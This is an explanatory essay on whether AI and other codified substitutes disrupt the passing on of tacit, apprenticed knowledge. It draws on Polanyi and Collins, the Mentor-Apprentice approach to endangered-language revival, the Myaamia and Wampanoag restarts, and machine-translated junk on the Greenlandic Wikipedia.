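# Does AI Break the Human Transmission of Tacit and Apprenticed Knowledge?

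## Tacit knowledge, written substitutes and what counts as a broken chain

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully put into words. A cyclist stays upright without being able to say how, and a native speaker immediately notices when a sentence sounds wrong. People have mostly acquired such knowledge from other people, by working beside them for months or years, or by growing up among them in the case of a first language. This passing on of skill through shared practice is living transmission.

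Codified substitutes are records, rules, devices or programs that deliver the result of a skill to a user who does not have it. They have long existed, and examples include dictionaries, workshop manuals, satellite navigation, surgical robots and now AI systems that translate, diagnose and prove theorems. Many are useful, and some do the job better than the people they replace. The worry is that fewer people in the next generation may do the work that used to teach the skill, and that the skill may be lost when its last holders are gone. The evidence on whether this happens is mixed, and how to read it depends a good deal on what "tacit" covers, which philosophers, sociologists and economists have argued over for decades.

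### Polanyi's master and apprentice

The term "tacit knowledge" goes back to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote that "there are things that we know but cannot tell," and gave cycling and swimming as examples. A cyclist may ride with no idea, or the wrong idea, of how balancing works. The often-quoted version, that we can know more than we can tell, is from *The Tacit Dimension* (1966).

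Part of the explanation is where a skilled person directs their attention. Kimble, in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, retells Polanyi's example of a carpenter driving a nail. The carpenter watches the nail and is only peripherally aware of the hammer, as something that guides the hand. The knowledge is in that background awareness, so the carpenter has no answer when asked about the hammer.

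Polanyi argued in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that an art that nobody can specify in detail "can be passed on only by example from master to apprentice", a line that Ide (2026) quotes at the head of an economic model of apprenticeship in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*. The master cannot put everything into instructions, so the apprentice has to learn the rest by watching and imitating, and in doing so picks up rules that the master follows without knowing them. Polanyi also wrote, in a line reprinted by Front Porch Republic, that "to learn by example is to submit to authority", since the apprentice has to trust the master's way of doing things before being able to judge it.

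The word "only" is too strong, because people also learn by trial and error, as Ide acknowledges, though much less efficiently than with a good mentor. Trial and error matters a great deal when no masters are left to teach.

### Three reasons for silence

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, thought that Polanyi had made the subject more mysterious than necessary. Collins's book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) sorts tacit knowledge by why nobody has put it into words, and his *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* gives a short restatement.

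Relational tacit knowledge stays unspoken only because someone is keeping a secret or an expert does not realise that a newcomer lacks a particular fact. A mechanic who always warms a part before fitting it, and has never thought to tell anyone, has knowledge of this sort. People can write it into a manual piece by piece, but until they do, a learner has to spend time with those who have it, as Collins found among scientists trying to build a new kind of laser.

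Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, and riding a bicycle is the standard example. Physicists can write down how a bicycle balances, but a rider cannot work through the rules fast enough to use them. Collins attributes this to how human bodies happen to be made. On the Moon, where things fall more slowly, a rider might just manage to balance by following instructions.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and individuals have it by taking part in that community. Speakers know which words are polite this year, and which have begun to sound dated, from living among other speakers. Collins also gives the example of a master baker. Machines can do much of the baker's work, but how far a loaf can depart from the ideal and still be acceptable depends on what the baker's society accepts. Collins sees no way at present to make collective tacit knowledge explicit, but adds that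 some genius might find one tomorrow.

Collins warns against assigning each skill to just one of the three kinds of tacit knowledge. When a reviewer offered a master craftsman's skill as an example of relational knowledge, Collins replied that the three kinds nearly always occur together in one activity. They also feel the same to the learner. So a manual may convey one part of a craft well and miss another, and nobody may notice the gap until the craftsman has gone.

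### Is it only expensive to write down?

Economists had a professional reason to be suspicious of the term "tacit". Firms can buy, sell and copy knowledge once someone has written it down, and management writers had come to use "tacit" for whatever nobody had written down yet. Cowan, David and Foray (2000) responded in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* with what they called a skeptical economist's guide.

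Their argument centres on the codebook, the shared dictionary or set of standards that people need to read a document. According to Kimble, they separate knowledge that people have already put into words, knowledge that nobody could put into words, and a large third kind that people could articulate but have not. They set the second kind aside as "not very interesting". The third kind covers two situations that look identical to a visitor. In one, nobody ever wrote anything down. In the other, a codebook exists, but the members of the group know it so well that they never open it. Cowan and colleagues think that in many studies that found scientists relying on tacit knowledge, the scientists were really using a codebook they had all memorised.

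Where no codebook exists, they say, whether anyone writes one depends on how the benefits compare with the work involved. Someone has to invent a vocabulary, settle disputes about whose account is right, and keep the codebook up to date. That work is worthwhile in a stable field, but may never be where the practice keeps changing.

This is a good argument against careless use of the word, and Collins and the economists agree about relational knowledge. Three other economists, Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall, found the argument much less convincing as an account of skill. In *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?* (2002), they objected that it conflates knowing facts with knowing how to do things, that a body of knowledge can rarely be written down without losing something, and that writing things down is not always progress. Kimble gives an example of such a loss from the copier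 company Xerox. In its early attempts to manage knowledge, Xerox recorded how the company thought the work should be done but ignored its staff's actual practices, which later proved vital.

The disagreement is about what the writing is for. Costs and benefits are the right terms if the aim is to have a result available at a reasonable price. But if the aim is that somebody should still be able to do the work, a text is only one ingredient, and success depends on what the text leaves out, which Cowan and colleagues found uninteresting. Their forgotten codebook is still relevant, because a community that believes it has lost a skill may still have the written instructions.

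### Substitutes trained on examples

For decades, engineers who wanted a machine to do expert work built programs called expert systems. They questioned specialists and turned the answers into if-then rules, so the programs left out whatever the specialists could not put into words.

Current AI systems learn from examples instead. Engineers gather very many examples of finished work, such as sentences with their translations or scans with their diagnoses. The program makes a guess for each example, and a training procedure measures the error and slightly adjusts the program's many internal numbers to reduce it. After enough rounds, the program gives good results on cases outside the collection. Nobody has to state a rule, so the master's inability to explain a skill, which was the obstacle in Polanyi's account, no longer prevents at least the performance from being reproduced.

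*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues that expertise could never have been put into rules, and that Collins's explanation of the bicycle, too many conditions and too little time, is the wrong sort of explanation. Rules come in separate steps, it argues, while an expert's judgments shade into and depend on one another, so no list of rules would be enough, however long. That seems too sweeping. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes a method in which a language model infers the pattern behind examples of experts' decisions and sets it out for novices as concrete steps in ordinary language. Some of what those experts could not put into words could therefore be put into words by other means, which places it in the economists' middle territory.

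Whether the program itself has tacit knowledge is a separate question. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that it can, on the philosopher Martin Davies's definition, which requires a system to implicitly represent rules that causally affect its behaviour. Collins would not say that a machine knows anything, because it does not share in human social life. Whether a skill survives among people depends on what users can do after using the program.

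Someone with a baking manual still has to bake. The book leaves out a lot, but the reader handles the dough, sees the loaf come out flat, and tries again. A trained system that delivers the loaf removes the occasion for this practice. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) takes up a distinction from an analysis of AI in art between a form, which can circulate, and the change in a person who makes such a form, which "can only be undergone". According to the same paper, this loss is the default but not inevitable, because some software developers who studied with AI did keep learning. They were the ones who worked through the problem themselves instead of taking the answer.

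### Deskilling, never-skilling and the broken chain

Deskilling and never-skilling are easy to confuse. Deskilling is when people lose a skill through lack of use, as when a navigator who could plot a course by hand no longer can after ten years of satellite positioning. Never-skilling is when newcomers fail to acquire a skill because a tool does the work they would have learned from.

Researchers can detect deskilling by testing the same people without the tool, before and after its introduction. Never-skilling leaves no earlier skill to measure, so researchers have to compare one generation of trainees with another, which takes years. Never-skilling is also more dangerous for transmission, because a rusty navigator has some chance of regaining the skill with practice and can probably still tell a good plot from a bad one, while a navigator who never learned has neither advantage.

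A chain is broken when no living practitioner can teach the skill to the old standard. This can happen long after its cause. Suppose people enter a profession at 25 and retire at 65, and new trainees stop learning one of its skills this year. The last person who has the skill will retire in forty years. For most of that time the profession will still have many competent people, and anyone who looks only at its output will see nothing wrong.

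Why a break should be so hard to mend is the subject of a mathematical model by Miton and DeDeo (2022), in *The cultural transmission of tacit knowledge*. They treat a skill as a list of small choices, which they call facets. In horse-riding one facet might be whether to raise or lower the hands, another whether to straighten or relax the back. Each has two settings, +1 and −1, and some settings go well together because of the way bodies, horses and saddles are built. The probability that a learner ends up with a particular pattern of settings σ is

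P(σ) = (1/Z) · exp( β Σ r_ij σ_i σ_j + τ Σ t_i σ_i )

Here r_ij is positive when facets i and j work best in the same setting and negative when they work best in opposite ones, and β is the learner's sensitivity to that fit. The second sum covers only the facets the teacher corrects. In it, t_i is the setting the teacher insists on, and τ is how strictly the learner obeys. Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

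When a skill had 30 facets, a teacher who corrected just four of them passed on a perfect copy in about 70 percent of cases. The learner found the other 26 settings by noticing what felt right. Miton and DeDeo compared this with learners who copy all 30 facets one by one with the same average error rate, about 15 percent per facet. Almost none of those learners got everything right. To reach 70 percent, they would have to keep errors down to about 1 percent per facet.

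Pupils who went wrong under the teacher often went very wrong, because bad habits support one another. When a whole generation settles on such a pattern, it teaches that pattern to the next, and the simulated tradition jumps to a different practice, usually a worse one. It then returns to the original only by accident. Miton and DeDeo therefore conclude that tacit knowledge, once lost, is essentially impossible to recover.

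That result comes from simulated learners, with randomly drawn values for how the facets fit, and the simulation contains no books, recordings or surviving objects, all of which a real community may have. In the equation, the teacher contributes only the right settings for a few facets, so a book that listed those settings would work equally well. It is hard to know which ones to list. The simulated teacher finds them by trying corrections on a learner and keeping those that help. A last practitioner who writes everything down without ever having had a pupil hasn't been able to test corrections this way, and could fill a long book with the 26 settings that learners find for themselves while leaving out the four that matter.

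### Four questions for every case

Timing alone does not show whether a substitute caused a skill to decline. The decline often comes first, since people tend to record a skill because it is already disappearing. Schools, wages, laws and migration also end skills without a machine being involved. The best evidence comes from comparing similar groups with and without the substitute, but it is scarce.

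Newcomers have to be tested without the tool to find out whether they still reach the old standard, because their assisted work shows how good the tool is. Sometimes nobody will need the old standard any more. Collins's baker shows a further complication. If the standard is collective, the people who could judge whether a newcomer has reached it are the same people who are disappearing.

A restart from records means recovering a skill from documents, recordings or surviving objects after the chain has broken and no living teacher remains. Collins's kinds of tacit knowledge suggest where this should work. Relational knowledge can be recovered if somebody happened to write it down. Somatic knowledge may be recovered through patient trial and error, as long as the learner's mistakes show in the material. Collective knowledge looks hardest to recover, since a record captures usage at only one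 moment and no community is left to correct the learner.

People tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence in front of them contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. Fluency makes this worse, and Collins (2024) remarks in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* that ChatGPT produces fabrications as smoothly as facts. Polanyi's apprentice also trusted the master without being able to judge the master's work, but other masters nearby could judge it. The remedy is a check that does not depend on the system that produced the output. A ship's officer can test the satellite position by taking a bearing on a lighthouse, for example, but only if the officer knows how to take one. A second program trained on the same examples is a poor replacement for such a check because it is likely to make the same mistakes.

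## Endangered languages: learning from speakers and learning from records

People learn their first language from other people, so languages are the plainest example of living transmission. Missionaries were already compiling dictionaries of North American languages in the seventeenth century, and several of those languages later lost all their speakers. The history points to causes other than written records taking the speakers' place.

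### Why parents stopped passing languages on

Estimates of the share of the world's languages that are endangered range from 43 to 63 percent, according to Bromham, Bowern and Sarmento Cabral's *Language endangerment* (2023). The paper compares languages with biological species and points out that a language, unlike a species, can disappear while the people who spoke it live on, because parents start raising their children in another language. Linguists call this language shift. Sometimes governments forced it by taking children away or punishing them for speaking their own language. Elsewhere, families switched because school, trade and paid work all happened in the dominant language.

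In Canada, residential schools cut thousands of Indigenous children off from their families' languages for most of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries (Boissonneault, Tallman and colleagues, *Projected speaker numbers and dormancy risks of Canada's Indigenous languages*, 2025). The Scottish researcher Paul Meighan writes in *Decolonizing the digital landscape* (2021) that his older relatives remember beatings for speaking Gaelic at school.

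Modern recording projects generally began after most of the damage to these languages was done. O'Grady (2017), in *Assessing Language Revitalization*, dates linguists' general concern about language loss to 1992, when Michael Krauss predicted "the death or the doom of 90% of mankind's languages" in the coming century. FirstVoices, an online archive of First Nations languages, was founded in British Columbia in the early years of the web.

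A more serious complaint against records is that an elderly speaker who spends a morning going through a word list with a linguist cannot spend that morning talking to a learner. Sullivan (2022), in *Accelerated Second Language Acquisition and Endangered Language Revitalization*, accuses linguists of responding to language endangerment with research that helps their careers and produces hardly any speakers. The complaint is fair, although some communities later had only such word lists to start from.

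### One child for each adult

The number of speakers is a poor guide to whether a language will last. Bromham and colleagues give the example of Neko, which has about 650 first-language speakers in one village in Papua New Guinea but is not endangered, because every generation learns it. Domari, spoken in the Middle East and North Africa, has over a quarter of a million speakers but is severely endangered, because most of them are elderly.

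Boissonneault and colleagues turned this observation into a projection for 27 Canadian languages, using the censuses of 2001 to 2021. Their central quantity is the average number of children whom each adult speaker raises in the language. Both parents count as speakers, so a value of about one keeps the numbers steady. The researchers estimate it from speakers' ages:

children per adult = (10.65 − 12.55 p) × C / W

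C is the number of speakers under five, W is the number aged 15 to 49, and p is the share of W aged 25 to 34. Suppose a language has 10 speakers under five and 100 aged 15 to 49, of whom 30 are between 25 and 34. The formula gives 0.69, so if nothing changes, the next generation of speakers will be about 70 percent as large as this one, and the generation after that a little under half as large.

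The researchers used these estimates to project each population to 2101 in five-year steps, drawing births and deaths at random, and ran the projection 3,000 times. In 2001 the number of child speakers per adult ranged from under 0.01 for Nisga'a, in British Columbia, to 1.9 for Atikamekw, in Quebec. In the median projection, Atikamekw would grow from about 4,200 speakers in 2001 to about 9,300 in 2101, while the Ojibwa languages would fall from about 18,000 to about 1,100.

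Projections for Nisga'a show that a break in transmission can take decades to become visible. By 2011, more than half of the simulated runs had no speaker under 15, but the chance that no one speaks Nisga'a doesn't reach 10 percent until 2086. For the roughly 75 years in between, the language still has speakers, most of them getting older.

The model assumes that past trends continue and that children learn only from their parents. It also leaves out everyone who learned the language later in life. In the Squamish Nation, which has more than 4,000 members and few first-language speakers, a tenth of the community is now learning the language, according to Bromham and colleagues. These learners would change the projected numbers only if they raised children in the language.

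### The Mentor-Apprentice method

Where the remaining speakers are too old to have small children, the language has to pass between adults. In California in the early 1990s, Julian Lang, a Karuk speaker, suggested pairing each elderly speaker with one adult learner. The linguist Leanne Hinton, Nancy Richardson, Mary Bates Abbott and others built a programme around the idea. The First Peoples' Cultural Council, a public body directed by First Nations, brought the programme to British Columbia in 2007. *Mentor-Apprentice Language Program Handbook* (Virtue, Gessner and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps.

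The mentor only has to be fluent, and doesn't need teaching experience or the ability to explain the grammar, which most native speakers of any language would struggle to do. The mentor and apprentice agree to spend 10 to 15 hours a week together without English, doing ordinary things such as laundry, cooking or berry picking. The apprentice chooses the topics and starts by learning a few phrases to use when stuck, such as "How do you say...?" and "Could you say it more slowly?"

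A session lasts between an hour and a half and four hours. It opens with greetings and small talk in the language. The pair then spend about five minutes agreeing on an activity and the words it will need, in English if the apprentice is a beginner. For the next 10 to 30 minutes they do the activity entirely in the language, and an apprentice who gets stuck has to point, mime or ask in the language. Afterwards they go over in English what the apprentice missed. They return to the language for tea, repeat the activity or an earlier one, and chat or play a game before planning the next meeting.

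Mentors speak in whole sentences. To teach the word for a cup, a mentor says that the cup is blue, asks where it is, pours tea into it and warns that it is hot. The handbook's rule of thumb is that a learner needs to meet a new word 20 times in 20 different situations. Reading and writing come later because they take time away from speech.

In these hours, apprentices learn some things that would be hard to put in any grammar, such as which questions are impolite, which stories belong to one season, and how humbly a speaker should talk. They learn these things by being with speakers, and this knowledge is close to what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge.

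Recordings play a small part. Saying the same sentence dozens of times exhausts a mentor, so the apprentice records it and replays it in the car. After every 100 hours, the apprentice talks, tells a story or acts out a scene for at least three other fluent speakers. Two people who meet several times a week stop noticing progress, and probably errors too, so these sessions provide an independent check as well as a social occasion.

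### What 900 hours achieve

The British Columbia programme aims for 900 hours over three years. A child who hears a language for ten hours a day reaches that total in three months.

The best-known study of the results comes from a partnership between the Council, the W̲SÁNEĆ School Board and the University of Victoria. Over three years, its researchers interviewed more than 60 apprentices, mentors and administrators, and went back to current apprentices as many as six times. NEȾOLN̲EW̲'s *Adult Indigenous contributions to reviving languages in British Columbia* (2020) reports that nearly 90 percent of the current apprentices said they spoke better. Some could speak the language three times as long as at the start before switching to English. Two-thirds of current and past apprentices had found language-related work, mostly in schools. *Reviving languages*, a later chapter by Onowa McIvor,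 Jacobs and Jenni, again finds that the method helped people learn and that they needed far more support than they got.

These are mostly learners' own reports, without a comparison group, and learners may misjudge their own ability. In NEȾOLN̲EW̲'s companion report of the same title (2018), twenty-one apprentices rated themselves on statements such as "I can use verbs to describe what I'm doing." Average scores for beginner-level speaking fell from 72 to 69 percent during the first year, then rose to 90 percent by the end of the second. The researchers think beginners had overrated themselves until they knew enough to see what they lacked. The average for intermediate speaking was only 59 percent at the end of the second year.

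Gessner, Green and Multani (2021), in *Indigenous adults revive languages in British Columbia through Mentor-Apprentice style learning*, report that 12 of the 14 apprentices who completed an 84-question assessment in both 2019 and 2020 improved. All 18 people surveyed who had finished 900 hours of Mentor-Apprentice learning felt more fluent, and 94 percent were passing the language on, most often within their families. Of the 21 who had not finished, 81 percent blamed paid work. NEȾOLN̲EW̲ recommends funding for 1,000 hours a year over three to five years.

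Apprentices learn, and many go on to teach. According to the First Peoples' Cultural Council's *Mentor-Apprentice Program Story*, one of them, Rosalie MacDonald, now teaches the Nedut'en language, most recently to 63 adults who all earned a diploma, and mentors her son. The Council chose to publicise her success, and it is much less clear whether apprentices in general reach their mentors' standard. O'Grady complains that most revitalization programmes barely assess their learners. Besides general ratings of fluency, he wants narrow tests of features that are easy to lose, such as whether a learner of Tlingit can hear and pronounce two consonants that English speakers confuse.

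Miriwoong, a language of Western Australia, has only about 20 verbs that carry tense and person, but they take some 1,600 forms, practically all irregular. Olawsky (2013), in *The Master-Apprentice Language Learning Program Down Under*, reports that younger and partial speakers use almost none of them. Fewer than 20 fluent speakers remained when he wrote, and the organisers had to relax their standard for male mentors because hardly any man was perfectly fluent. The closely related Gajirrabeng language was also in the programme until its last fluent speaker was gone. Olawsky expects adult learners to simplify a complex grammar within a generation.

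### Books and software on their own

Sullivan writes that no data suggest any adult has become a competent speaker from a grammar book or a computer program alone. Sullivan also promotes a competing classroom method, in which a teacher works through rows of pictures without using English, and the evidence that it works better comes largely from the experience of people who use it. Few researchers have looked for adults who learned from books or programs alone, so the missing data do not prove that it is impossible, but the claim is plausible. One study of apps for Navajo, Cherokee and Chickasaw, which Sullivan cites, found that users liked the design but wanted more accurate spelling and pronunciation. Meighan notes that much of the early digital material did not go beyond single words and phrases.

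Someone learning a language alone gets very little feedback. A person baking alone from a manual can see that a loaf is flat, but a person practising speech alone from a book doesn't hear that a verb is badly formed. Learners need other people to look puzzled, laugh, or repeat the sentence correctly. Communities with no speakers left to do this have the most reason to test Sullivan's claim.

### Restarting Myaamia and Wampanoag

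Bromham and colleagues report that many such communities dislike the word "extinct" and prefer to call their languages sleeping. Miami-Illinois, the language of the Miami or Myaamia people, lost its last fluent speakers around the middle of the twentieth century. The United States had earlier moved many Miami from Indiana to Kansas and then to what is now Oklahoma. The language remained mostly in written records. French Jesuits had compiled large dictionaries around 1700, and about two centuries later the linguist Albert Gatschet and the historian Jacob Dunn wrote down stories and word lists from some of the last speakers.

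The linguist David Costa worked through these manuscripts for a dissertation he finished in 1994. Their writers had marked the difference between long and short vowels, and the breath before certain consonants, inconsistently or not at all, although both can change a word's meaning. So Costa compared how different writers had spelled the same word and looked up its relatives in other Algonquian languages, some of which still had speakers. Daryl Baldwin, a citizen of the Miami Tribe of Oklahoma, began learning from this material in the early 1990s, and he and his wife Karen raised their children with the language. The Myaamia Center at Miami University in Ohio now carries on the research and teaching.

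Wampanoag, in south-eastern Massachusetts, had been without fluent speakers since the nineteenth century, but its written record is unusually rich. The missionary John Eliot and his Native collaborators published a complete Bible in the language in 1663, and Wampanoag people who could write left deeds, wills and petitions. Jessie Little Doe Baird helped to found a reclamation project in 1993 and then studied linguistics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with Kenneth Hale. She and her colleagues worked from the written records and used living Algonquian languages to determine sounds and word forms that the records left uncertain. Her daughter was the first child in more than a century to grow up with Wampanoag from birth.

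The revival of Wampanoag could not recover how speakers in 1700 sounded when they teased a friend, and Bibles and land deeds contain little of the language parents used to put a toddler to bed. Where no word survives, learners build one from the language's own roots or adapt one from a related language.

These restarts are the best evidence against the view, which Miton and DeDeo drew from their simulation, that lost tacit knowledge never comes back. They are weaker evidence that a book is enough, because Baldwin and Baird had trained linguists to help them and families to talk to. They also borrowed indirectly from living speakers of related languages. Communities that speak Haida or Ktunaxa would not have that last kind of help, since neither language has known relatives. Boissonneault and colleagues' median projection leaves both without first-language speakers in 2101, though modern sound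 recordings could partly make up for the lack of related languages. Nobody can measure how close the new Wampanoag is to the old, since no older speaker is alive to judge.

### New speakers and old ones

Where old speakers are still alive, they judge how learners speak, sometimes unkindly. Researchers call people who did not learn a language at home but have become competent and use it "new speakers". *Language and Cognition in Gaelic-English Young Adult Bilingual Speakers* (Garraffa, Obregon and colleagues, 2020) summarises earlier findings that new speakers of Scottish Gaelic often regard their own Gaelic as less pure than that of native speakers, but are more willing to use it in different settings, and that native speakers sometimes answer them in English.

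Gaelic has no general word for "yes", so a traditional speaker answers a question by repeating its verb. Younger speakers tend to answer with the Gaelic for "is" or "is not" whatever the verb was, roughly as if someone replied "is" to "Did you eat?" Traditional speakers find this ungrammatical. Garraffa and colleagues attribute it to the influence of English. English has also influenced native speakers, who use it more and more within the family. The researchers' experiment tested English grammar and attention in 48 teenagers, so it does not show how good their Gaelic was.

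The gap between older speakers and learners is wider in Brittany. Older Breton speakers grew up with local dialects and many French loanwords, while learners often acquire a standard Breton with newly coined Celtic words and speak it with a French accent. When the two groups meet, they may find it easier to speak French. In British Columbia, participants told NEȾOLN̲EW̲ that they worried about changes in apprentices' pronunciation.

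This could be loss, or the change that every living language undergoes. Bromham and colleagues accept both descriptions in the case of young Australians who speak Gurindji Kriol, a mixture of a traditional language and an English-based one with features found in neither. A useful test is whether the generations can still talk to each other. Latin became Italian over centuries without any generation being unable to understand its grandparents. When an elder and a learner give up and switch to English or French, they have lost a way of talking to each other that ordinary change would have kept. An occasional "yes" does not cause that, and a learner who says it every day with friends is probably doing more for Gaelic than a purist who stays silent.

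### Speech recognition, robots and tutors

Speech recognition software turns recorded speech into text, which could save a community years of typing and make old tapes searchable. It normally needs enormous amounts of data, and OpenAI trained its Whisper system on 680,000 hours of audio. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built a recogniser for Māori from just over 300 hours of audio contributed by members of the public. It controls the use of the system through its own licence. Both figures appear in the notes to Tech for Everyone's *Michael Running Wolf*. Running Wolf, a Northern Cheyenne engineer, co-founded the First Languages AI Reality initiative, which works on speech recognition for Indigenous languages and aims to leave communities in control.

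Community control matters because many earlier language resources lacked it. Meighan cites a survey of 50 websites on Native American and Canadian Indigenous languages. Groups ran 19 of the sites, and a tribal member or official tribal organisation had created only four of those. Newer projects also give learners something to make. NPR's *Meet the robots programmed by kids to speak their Indigenous languages* (2026) reports that Danielle Boyer, a member of the Sault Ste. Marie Tribe in Michigan, designs robots that children program to speak Anishinaabemowin. To program a sentence, a child first has to find out how to say it. Boyer's grandmother is one of the last fluent speakers of their dialect.

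Conversational AI tutors could let apprentices practise between meetings and hear a phrase as often as they need. This would meet a real need, since Gessner and colleagues found that 76 percent of the apprentices who did not finish had felt isolated. But a good speech recogniser has to identify words despite a poor accent, so a learner whose words it transcribes correctly may still be pronouncing them badly. A tutor that generates sentences can also make mistakes a beginner cannot detect, as with the faulty machine-written text on the Greenlandic Wikipedia. The hours of audio used to build a system are a measure of the effort involved, and only tests of learners with and without it would show whether it helps them speak better.

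Until then people have to do the checking, and fluent speakers are not the only ones who can. In the 2021 census, 14,020 Canadians had an Indigenous mother tongue that they still understood but could no longer speak well enough for a conversation, according to Statistics Canada's *Silent speakers of Indigenous languages in Canada* (2026). Nearly half of the people whose mother tongue was a Tutchone language, from Yukon, were silent speakers. Many silent speakers can hear at once when a pronunciation or a rhythm is wrong.

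## Machine translation on the Greenlandic and Inari Saami Wikipedias

About 57,000 people speak Greenlandic, and children in Greenland grow up with it, so plenty of people could check what a machine writes in the language. Yet the Greenlandic Wikipedia filled up with text that most Greenlanders would have found absurd, because hardly any of them were reading or editing it.

### An encyclopedia without readers

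The Greenlandic Wikipedia dates from about 2003. Kenneth Wehr, a young German who had moved to Copenhagen to study Greenlandic, took charge of it around 2021, when it had some 1,500 articles. People who did not speak the language had written nearly all of them, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025). Wehr thinks perhaps one or two Greenlanders had ever contributed. A growing number of articles were unedited machine translations. One gave Canada a population of 41, and others contained random strings of letters where the software had found no Greenlandic word.

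An attentive volunteer who knew no Greenlandic could have caught the claim that Canada had 41 inhabitants, because a number that wrong stands out in any language, but noticing bad grammar requires knowing the language. The sentences probably looked like Greenlandic to the people who pasted them in, who had no way to check.

Wehr began by deleting almost everything. He then looked for Greenlandic speakers to write replacements, but found hardly anyone who wanted to, so he proposed closing the edition. The Language Committee, volunteers who oversee the opening and closing of Wikipedia's language editions, accepted the proposal on 12 September 2025. In *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, the member who signed as MF-W wrote that only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, the edition had barely grown in five years, and most articles were short or unintelligible. MF-W wrote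 that the machine-made text had come first from experimental Greenlandic translators and later from tools such as Google Translate, and feared that the nonsense "could misrepresent the language". The remaining content would move to the Incubator, where the Wikimedia Foundation keeps trial editions.

MF-W also mentioned that people in Greenland seemed to view the project negatively. This may be partly because Danish dominates higher education and many legal documents there, as Eurac Research's *Greenland* describes. Greenlanders can also look things up on the much larger Danish Wikipedia. Greenlandic itself is widely written outside Wikipedia. Teenagers text in it, the government legislates in it, and Oqaasileriffik, the country's Language Secretariat, offers dictionaries, a spellchecker, a database of approved terms and its own translation program. The standard of good Greenlandic never depended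 on Wikipedia, so the bad pages probably had little effect on how Greenlanders speak. They were a greater risk to foreigners and to software developers looking for samples of the language.

### Few speakers, careful editing

Inari Saami, from the area around Lake Inari in northern Finland, has fewer than 500 speakers. Decades ago, only four speakers were children, but the community has since rebuilt transmission through Inari Saami nurseries and adult courses. The Inari Saami Wikipedia has about 6,400 articles, each copy-edited by a fluent speaker. It has at least 12 articles per speaker, compared with one for every 38 speakers in the Greenlandic edition when it was active.

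The Inari Saami volunteers use the encyclopedia to develop the written language, and they would rather have fewer pages than bad ones. This account comes from the people who run the project, so it is better evidence of how they work than of how good the result is. Still, it suggests that a language's size is a poor explanation for what went wrong in Greenlandic. A few fluent people who care about the pages can exclude or correct machine output, as long as they can read articles as fast as they arrive.

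Very large editions also have trouble with AI translation, but editors there notice it. The Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit, pays people to translate articles with the help of language models. It has published more than 1,500, about as many as the entire Greenlandic edition once had. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that one of the association's drafts cited a particular page of a book as its source for the origins of the La Bourdonnaye family. Ilyas Lebleu, a volunteer editor, looked up the page and found nothing about the family. Lebleu then spot-checked a few of the association's translations and found swapped sources and sentences with no source at all.

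Editors of the English-language Wikipedia agreed that a translator who receives four warnings within six months will lose the right to edit after one more failure. They could do this because that edition has a great many editors, some of whom enjoy checking footnotes.

As of March 2026, Wikipedia's list of its editions had 361 entries, 16 of them closed. The Greenlandic closure need not be permanent. Nawat, an Indigenous language of El Salvador with few remaining native speakers, spent 16 years in the Incubator before becoming a full edition in January 2026. Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the project was dormant for many of those years, until a group revived it by recruiting and training contributors. Greenlandic has far more potential contributors than Nawat, but reviving its edition would require some of them to want an encyclopedia.

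### The training-data loop

Other small editions have the same problem. MIT Technology Review audited the edition in Inuktitut, a close relative of Greenlandic spoken in Arctic Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine translation. Volunteers working on four African languages estimated that 40 to 60 percent of the content in their editions was uncorrected machine translation. Noah Ha'alilio Solomon, who teaches Hawaiian at the University of Hawaiʻi, said that about 35 percent of the words on some Hawaiian pages were incomprehensible.

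In northern Nigeria, Abdulkadir Abdulkadir corrects articles in Fulfulde, a language of herders and farmers across the Sahel. He had to repair a largely illegible article on cowpeas, an important crop there. Translation tools would have been little help, since Google Translate translated the Fulfulde word for January as June, and ChatGPT as August or September.

These pages matter beyond Wikipedia because developers use them to train translation software. A volunteer who does not know the language pastes in a machine translation. A developer who needs text in that language then downloads the edition, which is free, easy to obtain and labelled by language. Training cannot distinguish good examples from bad ones, so the software learns some of the errors. Another volunteer uses that software to write more pages, which the next developer also downloads.

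Small languages are far more exposed to this than large ones. *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026) puts a language in its lowest tier if a large cleaned collection of web text has at most five million words of it, and requires more than 100 billion words for its highest tier. If volunteers added 1,000 faulty pages of 200 words each, those 200,000 words would equal 4 percent of a five-million-word collection, but only 0.0002 percent of a collection of 100 billion.

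The evidence for the first half of the loop is fairly good. The faulty pages exist, although the Inuktitut figure is a magazine's estimate and Solomon's is one expert's reading of certain pages. Faulty text also gets into training collections. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer and colleagues (2022) inspected samples from 205 collections of web text, each in a single language. At least 15 had no usable text, and in many others fewer than half the sentences were acceptable. For some languages, much of the available text comes from Wikipedia. In 2020 it was estimated to supply more than half of the training text for models translating Malagasy, Yoruba and Shona, each of which has millions of speakers.

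It is much harder to show that the bad pages made translation worse. A direct test would train two versions of a translation model, one with the faulty pages and one without, and have speakers compare the results. Outsiders cannot run this test on the large AI companies' models because the companies keep their training data confidential. A model could also translate Greenlandic poorly for other reasons.

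In *Tokenization on Trial*, Ploeger, Saucedo and colleagues (2025) trained machine translation models between Danish and Greenlandic only on human-translated legislation, with no Wikipedia pages. The results were still weak. On BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human one, the best scores were 10.1 for translation into Greenlandic and 21.5 into Danish. The training data had fewer than 42,000 pairs of matching passages, which is very little for this kind of training.

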